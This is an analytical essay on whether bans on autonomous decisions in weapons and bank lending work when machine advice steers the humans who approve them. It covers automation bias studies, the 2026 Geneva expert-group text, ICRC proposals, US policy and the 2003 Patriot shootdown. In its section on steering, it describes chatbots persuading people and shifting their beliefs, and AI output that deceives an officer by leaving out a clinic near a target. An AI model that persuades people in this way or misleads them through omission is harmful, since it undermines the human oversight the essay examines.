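# Can bans on autonomous decisions in weapons and banking work if machines steer the humans who decide?

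## What the bans require and why critics doubt them

A ban on autonomous decisions forbids machines to make and carry out certain choices on their own. A human must make or approve each one. Governments and campaigners have proposed such bans mostly for weapons, where the choice is whom or what to attack, and for consumer credit, where it is who gets a loan. Supporters want a person to weigh each case and answer for the result.

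The most detailed proposal for weapons comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose role under the Geneva Conventions is to protect people in armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a human has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a military vehicle, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The definition does not require AI, and it includes landmines. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and that restricts the rest by type of target, duration, area and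 human supervision. It argues that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot hand this judgment to a machine.

Human Rights Watch (2025) and Stop Killer Robots, the campaign it co-founded, call for "meaningful human control over the use of force". States still dispute the details in treaty talks, but the core requirement is that a human must understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon does. In banking, European data protection law restricts the "solely automated decision", which a machine makes without real human involvement and which has legal or similarly significant effects. The standard example is a computer refusing someone a loan.

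### Four ways to divide a decision

Suppose a drone is circling over a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher. Or suppose a woman has asked her bank for an €8,000 car loan. There are several ways a human and a machine can share the decision, whether it is about attacking the truck or approving the loan.

| Arrangement | The strike | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous decision | The drone matches the truck to a target profile and fires. | The software refuses the application and sends the letter. |
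| Human on the loop | The operator sees a ten-second countdown and can cancel; otherwise the drone fires. | The software refuses; a supervisor watches the refusals go out and can stop one. |
| Human in the loop | The drone picks out the truck and fires only if the operator approves. | The software drafts a refusal; nothing goes out until a loan officer signs. |
| Decision support | Software rates the truck a likely launcher; an officer decides whether to attack it, and with what. | Software scores the applicant and recommends refusal; a loan officer decides. |

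Navies and armies already use weapons with a human on the loop. For example, close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, let a human user cancel or suspend an attack. The line between a human in the loop and decision support is less clear than it looks in the table, because a screen with a recommendation and an "approve" button fits both descriptions. The difference is mostly formal, in that a decision support system has no power to act, even after a human approves its recommendation.

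A ban prohibits machines from acting alone and, depending on the draft, also prohibits some arrangements in which a human only watches. It still allows machines to advise the humans who decide. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons expressly does not cover decision-support systems, which the organisation addresses in separate recommendations.

### The objection

Critics doubt that moving from the top of that table to the bottom achieves much. Their argument has four premises:

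1. A ban on autonomous decisions works by putting a human decision between the machine and the act.
2. The machine's output strongly shapes that human decision.
3. A decision shaped in this way is no real check on the machine.
4. No practical rule can prevent this.

If all four hold, the ban changes the paperwork but not the outcome. The loan officer has forty files to clear before lunch, so when the software marks the woman's file "refuse", the officer signs the letter in their own name, and she still has no car.

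A ban on autonomous decisions changes what happens only when the human overrides the machine's recommendation. For the human to be a real check that improves outcomes, the overrides must also fall mainly on cases where the machine was wrong. Suppose a loan officer reverses one in ten recommendations at random. If the software is right nine times in ten, the officer spoils, on average, nine good decisions for every bad one corrected, even though the records show plenty of human involvement. The number of overrides is therefore not enough to establish whether a human is checking the recommendations.

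The premises are also different sorts of claim, and a defender of bans needs to refute only one of them. The claim that a ban works by inserting a human decision describes the rule. Experiments can test how strongly machine output shapes that decision. Whether a shaped decision still counts as a check is partly a conceptual question, since a doctor who prescribes on the strength of a blood test has let a machine shape the decision, and nobody calls the prescription a sham. The last premise is a pessimistic prediction about institutions.

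### How a machine's output can steer a person

From here on, "steering" means any change that a machine's output makes in what a human decides, whether or not anyone intended it. It happens in several ways, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

The most obvious way software can steer a decision is by choosing what to show. An officer who receives a list of twelve suspicious trucks thinks about those twelve and never considers a thirteenth that the software ranked too low. A number can also act as an anchor. Someone who reads "87 percent likely to be a launcher" before looking at the image will tend to adjust from 87 rather than start afresh. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses research on mental shortcuts, including anchoring on the first suggestion, and cites evidence that making users think slowly and deliberately can counteract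 this anchoring.

A machine's good record also steers the people who use it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's 2016 conclusion that people over-relied significantly more on aids that were constantly highly accurate than on aids whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore not solve the problem, since each improvement may leave people less able to catch the errors that remain. People may also lose skill. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it.

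Critics also doubt that human supervisors have time to intervene. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet air defence officer who in 1983 judged that the alarms reporting a nuclear attack were false. Petrov had thirty minutes, but many of today's systems act in milliseconds, so a supervisor can only watch. Leins and Kaspersen add that people who watch machines for long get bored and stop paying attention.

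Chatbots can also steer people by arguing, which a gauge or a credit score cannot do. A language model can give the loan officer reasons to refuse a loan and answer each doubt. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the model's opinions, both in their text and in their own beliefs. Persuasion has become the best-known form of steering because of experiments in which chatbots changed how people meant to vote. Finally, output can deceive, for instance by describing the truck accurately but leaving out the clinic beside it so that the officer will approve the strike.

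Only some of this is manipulation, which means intentionally steering people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. A short list, an anchor, a good record or a countdown can steer an officer even if no one planned it. Argument is a harder case, because a person who changes their mind for a sound reason has been steered but may have made a better decision as a result.

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

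The psychological research behind the second premise dates back to at least the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people's judgment changed as computers took over more of the work in aircraft cockpits. They used the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

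In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on part of this work, Skitka described an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for six others.

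Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

Both sides of the argument about bans can use these figures. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the humans who used it scored almost exactly what it would have scored alone, as the critics predict. But the humans without it scored lower. The participants were undergraduates doing a game-like task in which mistakes had no consequences, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be in a bank or a military headquarters.

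Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference, which is discouraging for rules that require a second person to confirm a decision. Telling students that they must verify every directive, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, made no difference either. Students who were taught about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this teaching did not reduce the number of events they missed.

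People may follow a computer's advice against contrary evidence because they see the evidence and discount it, or because they never look at it. To separate the two explanations, Skitka gave people written scenarios that showed the computer's advice and the gauge reading side by side, each with its reliability stated. The preference for the computer vanished. People in the simulator had apparently stopped checking the gauges once the aid was reporting on them. This is more hopeful than if they had seen the readings and discounted them, because a designer can more easily put evidence in front of people than make them respect it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, also gives attention the central role.

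Research broadly confirms that the bias exists but is less clear about its size. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. They describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. A loan officer who can accept the score with a click but must write a page of reasons to depart from it is in much the same position.

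People also err in the opposite direction, rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. This is called algorithm aversion. Both errors can occur in the same population. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, people with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to aversion, while automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. An averse officer doesn't rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations, but often rejects them when they are right.

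### Who holds what

The cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz makes a version of the objection that does not depend on automation bias. In an essay for MIT Technology Review in April 2026, Maoz called the human in the loop an illusion because of an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the strike. The operator sees that the software has picked the truck but not what it computed to reach that choice. On this view, even an alert, sceptical operator with an hour to spare would fail as a check, because there would be nothing to inspect. Maoz proposes research into the inner workings of AI systems, partly with methods from the study of human intention.

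A published reply agreed that oversight may be an illusion and that such research deserves support, but rejected the talk of AI intentions. Its main example was an American strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to outdated intelligence. A hidden aim in the software was not needed to explain the failure, and human analysts, lawyers and commanders had also approved the target. The reply proposed measuring how often the human chain harms civilians and admitting an AI component only if it does better in published tests. It noted that a naval officer is responsible for firing a missile even without understanding the guidance algorithm, provided the officer knows how the missile performs and how it fails. That is a fair answer to Maoz as long as the tests resemble the war. They may not, because enemies change their behaviour once fighting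 starts and pre-war data can quickly stop being representative, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*.

Some writers on military affairs also doubt human control, but for different reasons. An article in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, predicts that people inside machine-speed systems will bundle decisions and defer to the AI, and so "at best maintain an illusion of human control". Another, in War on the Rocks, argues that systems sometimes perform worse with a human in the loop than without one, and that insisting on one can distract from better safeguards.

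Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accept much of the psychology but reject the claim that no practical rule can help. Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control and wants states to work out measures against it. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield*, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, warned the UN Security Council that the speed and scale of decision-support systems might lead to "simple rubber-stamping". The ICRC nonetheless thinks armies can prevent this, and its recommendations are fairly concrete. It says developers should build interfaces that let users challenge an output. Users should check the output against every other source reasonably available and never base a legal judgment on it alone. Armies should train people to recognise automation bias, deliberately slow the process at certain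 points (the military term is "tactical patience"), and review afterwards how people responded to the machine. The ICRC presents these recommendations as preliminary and does not cite trials in which they worked in combination.

Some military researchers hope training will help. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, meaning they came closer to relying on the algorithm as much as it deserved. The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers answering a twelve-minute survey about an imaginary target, so the result is weak evidence of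 how an officer would use the same advice in combat.

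## Writing the ban for weapons in Geneva and Washington

Governments negotiate rules for autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block any rule. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant the experts had to agree on the rules' content before anyone decided whether the rules would be binding. The Netherlands led the drafting from 2024 through a "rolling text" that changed from session to session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted the final version in report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The text is not a treaty and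 creates no new obligations, but later negotiators will probably start from its wording.

### Does one click take a weapon outside the definition?

The agreed rules apply only to the weapons that paragraph 25 covers. That paragraph characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

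If the drone over the truck cannot fire until its operator presses "approve", a human being operating the system intervenes before every strike, and on the plain meaning of the words the drone is not an autonomous weapon. The wording sets no minimum for what the operator must know or how long they must look, so someone who approves strikes on forty trucks in forty minutes has still intervened in each one.

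The word "capable" closes part of this gap because it makes the definition depend on what the system can do, whatever mode the crew selects. If the drone has a setting that lets it fire without approval, it meets the definition even while the operator is approving every shot. The operator's click takes a weapon outside the definition only if the weapon cannot fire without it.

A government might also argue that a human intervenes by loading the target profile before launch. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, ruled this out by keeping a system within the definition even if a human operator had set the target's parameters. Without this rule, almost nothing would count as autonomous. The rule was the first of three riders, and the last left the definition open to later changes. The adopted paragraph has a rider at 25(c) similar to the last one, so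 the rule about parameters probably survived too.

Human-on-the-loop systems are inside the definition on any natural reading. An operator who watches a countdown and does nothing has not intervened.

Decision-support software is harder to classify. Earlier drafts of the definition covered only "functionally integrated" components, but the adopted phrase is "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari explains the difference with a military weather station. The station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, different units may spot and confirm the target in each attack. Sari argues that the new wording, read literally, could cover anything capable of contributing to such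 an attack, and states might then have to conduct legal weapons reviews of those assets. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

Even on Sari's broad reading, whether the definition applies depends on where the software sends its output. A program that rates trucks and passes the ratings straight to a drone that fires on them could be part of an autonomous weapon. If the same program shows the ratings to an officer who then orders the strike, a human has intervened and the definition no longer applies. The software that proposed targets for human approval in Gaza and Iran therefore falls outside the definition. The officer must still obey international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions, but the new text adds no rule on how the officer should treat the machine's advice.

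### What survived from the December draft

The December draft opened with a warning that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, and the final months showed why.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | No use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires | Still in the July draft; the agreed text contains prohibitions |
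| Making, acquiring and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain", with a small exception for training and countermeasures | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
| Targets | Military objects only, within a defined perimeter | The July draft no longer confined weapons to objects that are military by nature |
| Duration and area | Named as limits on the scale of an operation | Still in the chair's proposal in the final week, over China's objection |
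| Number of engagements | Named as a limit alongside duration and area | The chair's final-week proposal left it out |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | A safeguard on bias was still in the draft of 3 September |

The surviving prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. International humanitarian law already forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whether or not a machine chooses the target. The clause on unpredictable weapons is more useful because it applies the old rule against indiscriminate attacks to a new problem. It bars commanders from using a weapon if they cannot foresee what it will do in the circumstances of its use.

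Some delegations rejected the word "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture and transfer as treaty language, an objection that recurs throughout the talks. The chair thought "should" would be worse, since it would weaken duties that states already have, so the chair removed the paragraph and left it for future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal but did not block the text, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

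A cap on the number of engagements is one of the few limits that bring a human back into the decision. If a drone may strike three times and must then wait for a new authorisation, someone has to look at the results of those three strikes. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked for the limit to be restored, while Denmark welcomed its removal. The chair's summary of changes from the day before adoption does not mention restoring it.

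The part of the text closest to the critics' objection is about automation bias. The December draft had one sentence on it, in a list of things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations", and named no measure, test or level of performance. On 3 September, Armenia thanked the chair for keeping "safeguards concerning reliability and bias". This suggests that the sentence survived in some form, but Armenia did not distinguish automation bias from bias in data.

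Even if the final text kept every word, the sentence would cover only people who work with autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without an intervention from their operators. The people most exposed to automation bias are those who approve a machine's recommendations one by one, and they mostly work with systems outside that definition. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that merely placing a human in front of a machine does not reduce the risks of military AI, and that what matters is whether that human can exercise appropriate judgment. The Geneva text offers some help with this to a crew that launches an autonomous drone, but very little to an intelligence officer reviewing a machine's ranked list.

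A late edit weakened the text further. Earlier wording required states to ensure that people understand how an autonomous weapon will behave. On 3 September the chair said that understanding "is difficult to ensure" and changed the wording to require only that states ensure the weapon can be understood. A manual that no operator has read might satisfy the new version. However, an army can test whether a manual is clear before it buys a weapon, while it cannot test in advance how attentive a tired operator will be.

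### Why the order of three words mattered

The longest argument of the final week was about the human role. The draft report used the phrase "human judgement and control". The chair proposed "control and human judgment", and the group adopted that word order. Without the word "human" in front of it, "control" might include control by a machine.

Pakistan objected on this ground. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that the new wording invites a reading in which a system controls itself. The United Kingdom supported the change because it regards human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. Israel also supported it, having long objected that the single phrase "human judgment and control" suggests that someone supervises the weapon continuously. In Israel's view, people can exercise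 judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. It also argued that the law does not require a human determination for each use.

Ireland proposed a compromise under which nobody would have had to control the weapon directly and constantly, but humans would have had to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment while it operates. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too quickly for a human to intervene meaningfully. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which no human can call off the attack, but added that an autonomous weapon's onboard software might still be able to abort it.

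Norway thought Singapore had misread the proposal. It argued that if the law requires a judgment at some point, a human must be able to apply the result at that point, but need not watch the whole flight. It added that one judgment before launch may not be enough, because attackers have a duty of constant care for civilians and so must reassess when circumstances change. A commander may rightly conclude at noon that an area contains only tanks, but that judgment does not protect a column of refugees that enters the area at one o'clock while the drone is still searching for targets.

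Pakistan drew what may be the most useful distinction in the debate, between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, the ability to act. A diligent commander satisfies a rule that requires only care, regardless of what the weapon could do once it was in the air. Under a rule that requires capacity, the commander must also have some means of limiting the weapon. The critics' objection to human control rests on the same distinction, because an operator who conscientiously reads every recommendation still lacks capacity without the time or information to reject one.

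Several delegations recognized the danger that human involvement could be token. Bangladesh warned against involvement that is "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria against "nominal or ineffective human involvement", but neither proposed a way to measure such involvement.

The ICRC, a champion of human control, told the group that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack by anticipating, directing and limiting them. It does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. On this view, the most important human decision often comes before launch, when someone sets the target type, the area and the time.

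This weakens the critics' second premise, at least for autonomous weapons. Software can easily steer an operator who has ten seconds to respond to a recommendation on a screen. Staff officers who decide a day ahead that drones may search one valley for forty minutes have time to check maps, consult colleagues and disagree. Software can still mislead them, because they depend on its test results and its map of where civilians live, but the limits they set apply even when nobody is paying attention to the drones.

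It is unclear how much of this the adopted text secures, because governments can interpret it differently. The chair later said that the core of the text requires control and human judgment, specifies how humans exercise them, and sets out relevant measures. Canada and Israel insisted that the measures are options rather than cumulative obligations, while the ICRC regarded all of them as required. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase about control and human judgment creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

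### What the Red Cross would prohibit outright

The ICRC considers the agreed elements a good basis for a treaty but not enough for one. It asked for two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the final session.

One addition would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that activate on the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty banning those mines. The other addition would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military however they are used, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

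The ICRC explains this limit with the example of a bus. If an army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers, the bus is a lawful target while it does so. An autonomous weapon that has learned to recognise the bus may strike it after it has gone back to carrying schoolchildren. The same mistake is much less likely with a tank, because a tank does not switch to civilian use.

The argument about people is similar. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at that moment, even though the uniform stays the same. The ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also fears that police forces would adopt them and armed groups would acquire them.

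Unlike a requirement for human control, these two rules and the ban on unpredictable weapons do not depend on anyone noticing an error. An army either has a drone that hunts people by itself or it does not, and a bored or hurried operator cannot turn such a ban into a formality. The objection that machines steer the humans who decide therefore hardly applies to this part of the proposal.

The ICRC's wording applies only to autonomous weapons. If a manufacturer adds an approval button to a drone that hunts people, and the drone cannot fire without it, the drone is no longer prohibited. The decision to fire then depends again on the person at the button, whom the machine may steer. The ban does make that button compulsory, which has some value if the person uses it well. But it may also push armies from the design the ICRC fears most towards the one critics consider a sham.

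Governments did not adopt either addition in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still enough to start treaty negotiations. Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

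### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported this. In late 2025 the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly, passed a resolution with 156 votes in favour, urging states to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. That vote cannot bind the convention in Geneva, where a single state can block agreement.

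The member states ended their Review Conference on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is complete. Jurist, a legal news service, attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down.

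The two governments gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, though in September it had found that the draft dealt well with prohibitions and regulation and had asked mainly for greater legal precision. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At the preparatory meeting it had called human control an important element of compliance but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes, and a rule written that way would not exclude much. Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

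China supported the principle of human control but opposed some of the measures that would put it into practice. During the final week in September, its delegate wanted human control at the core of the text and favoured the original word order. In the same speech, the delegate asked the group to remove the limits on duration and geographical scope because they were too restrictive. Before the Review Conference, China asked for a mandate that every member could accept.

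European states were divided in these debates. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the demand for a binding protocol with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. France had said in September that it could accept the draft as it stood. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus, and defended the Geneva forum for its legal and military expertise. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

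Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The figure combines committed advocates with governments that have merely not refused, so it shows how many states might join a treaty more than how hard they are pushing for one. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and campaigners called the mandate diluted. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the open questions, and the Review Conference has now tested that prediction.

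### Could anyone enforce a weapons ban?

Governments that want the weapons are not alone in doubting that a ban can be enforced. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a line of software, and an engineer can change that line after the inspector leaves. The definition in paragraph 25 makes enforcement harder, because what a system is "capable" of may depend on a setting that no outsider can see.

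Defenders of a ban point to blinding lasers. In 1995 the states in the same Geneva convention agreed a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors, and it applies only to lasers designed for that purpose, which is as hard to see from outside as a software setting. Armies can still use lasers for rangefinding and guidance. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. The example shows that states will sometimes accept and mostly respect a rule that nobody can verify by inspection.

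The ban on blinding lasers may be a limited precedent, because armies had many other ways to disable a soldier and little need of the lasers. Autonomy is more valuable, and the war in Ukraine has made it more so. Both sides there jam the radio links between drones and pilots. When the link fails, a drone is useless unless it can finish the attack without human approval. A strict rule requiring approval for each strike would therefore put the side that obeys it at a disadvantage, especially where the jamming is worst.

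The Red Cross proposal meets this objection better than a general requirement for human approval. A drone that lost its link could still strike a tank by itself, provided that people had limited the target type, the area and the time in advance. To attack infantry, commanders would need a drone with a working link or a different weapon. That would be a real military loss, but a smaller one than giving up autonomy altogether.

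Rivals may still cheat on a ban or refuse to join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but more than 160 other states did. Those members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the treaty made the weapon disreputable even among some states that had not signed. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never accepted the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers might likewise change how most armies behave in peacetime but lose the members with the most dangerous neighbours.

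Better records could help a little with verification. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A protected log of who approved what, and when, would give an investigator something to examine after a strike. But the investigator would need access to the log, and the December draft left investigations to each state's own internal mechanisms, so a government that wanted to hide an unlawful strike would control the evidence.

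### Washington's rule

The United States has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. The directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people often describe it as doing one or the other.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that this definition depends on the human's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple weapon can therefore count as autonomous, while an advanced missile does not if an operator chooses its target.

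American policy permits autonomous weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. American officials have explained that the phrase does not require a human to control the weapon manually, and that people may exercise their judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The American delegation made a similar argument in Geneva about measures taken before launch.

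Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attack. The Pentagon must also test weapons under realistic conditions and make their interfaces "readily understandable to trained operators", so that operators can make informed decisions about using the weapons. The interface requirement is the closest the directive comes to protecting operators from being steered, though an operator may understand a display well and still trust it too much.

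The operator's click also affects whether a weapon needs senior review under the directive. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, and the Pentagon can normally develop it without that review. The exemption disappears if the weapon has a mode in which it can act autonomously. As in paragraph 25, what matters is what the weapon was built to do, and a weapon that truly depends on human approval escapes the stricter procedure, however little thought goes into the approval. A manufacturer who wants to avoid months of review therefore has a good reason to add an approval button.

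The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to it, but that requirement does not let Congress block them.

In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew public attention to the weakness of a policy without a statute behind it. Anthropic wanted to keep barring the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials answered that the law and their own policies already set the limits, and that a contractor should not add others. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated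 the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic took the government to court.

The Pentagon had a point about who should decide. A restriction in a contract binds one supplier, and the military can go to another. If elected governments want the limit to apply to every company, they can legislate for it. Anthropic's argument was also narrower than that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that machines should not target people at all. Amodei objected that the systems were not yet reliable, a problem that better models could fix.

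Neither restriction stopped the military from using Claude to analyse intelligence or plan operations, and Amodei presented such work as evidence of Anthropic's support for national defence. Anthropic therefore drew the same line as the diplomats in Geneva, under which a model could help an officer choose a target but could not fire the missile.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would put a similar rule into law. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, with a waiver for extraordinary circumstances. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, and Congress would at least know about any waiver, because the defence secretary would have to justify it to them. But an officer who authorised every strike the software recommended would appear to comply fully with the bill.

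## Identifying aircraft with machine advice: two shootdowns and later experiments

Air defence crews have relied on machine advice for decades because an incoming missile leaves them little time to identify it. Two of their mistakes come up constantly in arguments about human control. In 2003 American soldiers with a Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet because they believed a computer that had mistaken it for a missile. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's computers held correct data about it. Writers tend to attribute the first mistake to too much trust in the machine and the second to too little. This is roughly right for the Patriot but less accurate for the Vincennes, where the official inquiry's account is more complicated than those in some later papers.

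Patriot defends troops and bases on land, while Aegis, the system on the Vincennes, defends warships. Each combines a radar, missiles and computers that help a crew tell friends from enemies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares their settings. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats and a human must order each launch (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets preset criteria unless someone stops it (a human "on the loop"). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, which makes Patriot, describes it as automated with a human override.

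### A jet that looked like a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

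The soldiers at the battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they fired.

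The Tornado hadn't answered because its IFF equipment was faulty, most likely after a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded it, and a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from answering that too. The soldiers could also have asked their battalion headquarters, which had a wider picture of the airspace. But their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could also have waited. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed, though waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is about to hit them.

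The board listed several contributory factors, most of which were in place before the Tornado took off. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad. The board thought the criteria should have fitted the weapons Iraq was known to have. The army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on recognising false alarms.

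This was automation bias, but the soldiers had little means of knowing that the computer was unreliable. The one check they made seemed to confirm what the screen showed, but it only repeated part of the computer's evidence, because the computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a reason to classify the track as hostile. A law requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, since humans approved the launch.

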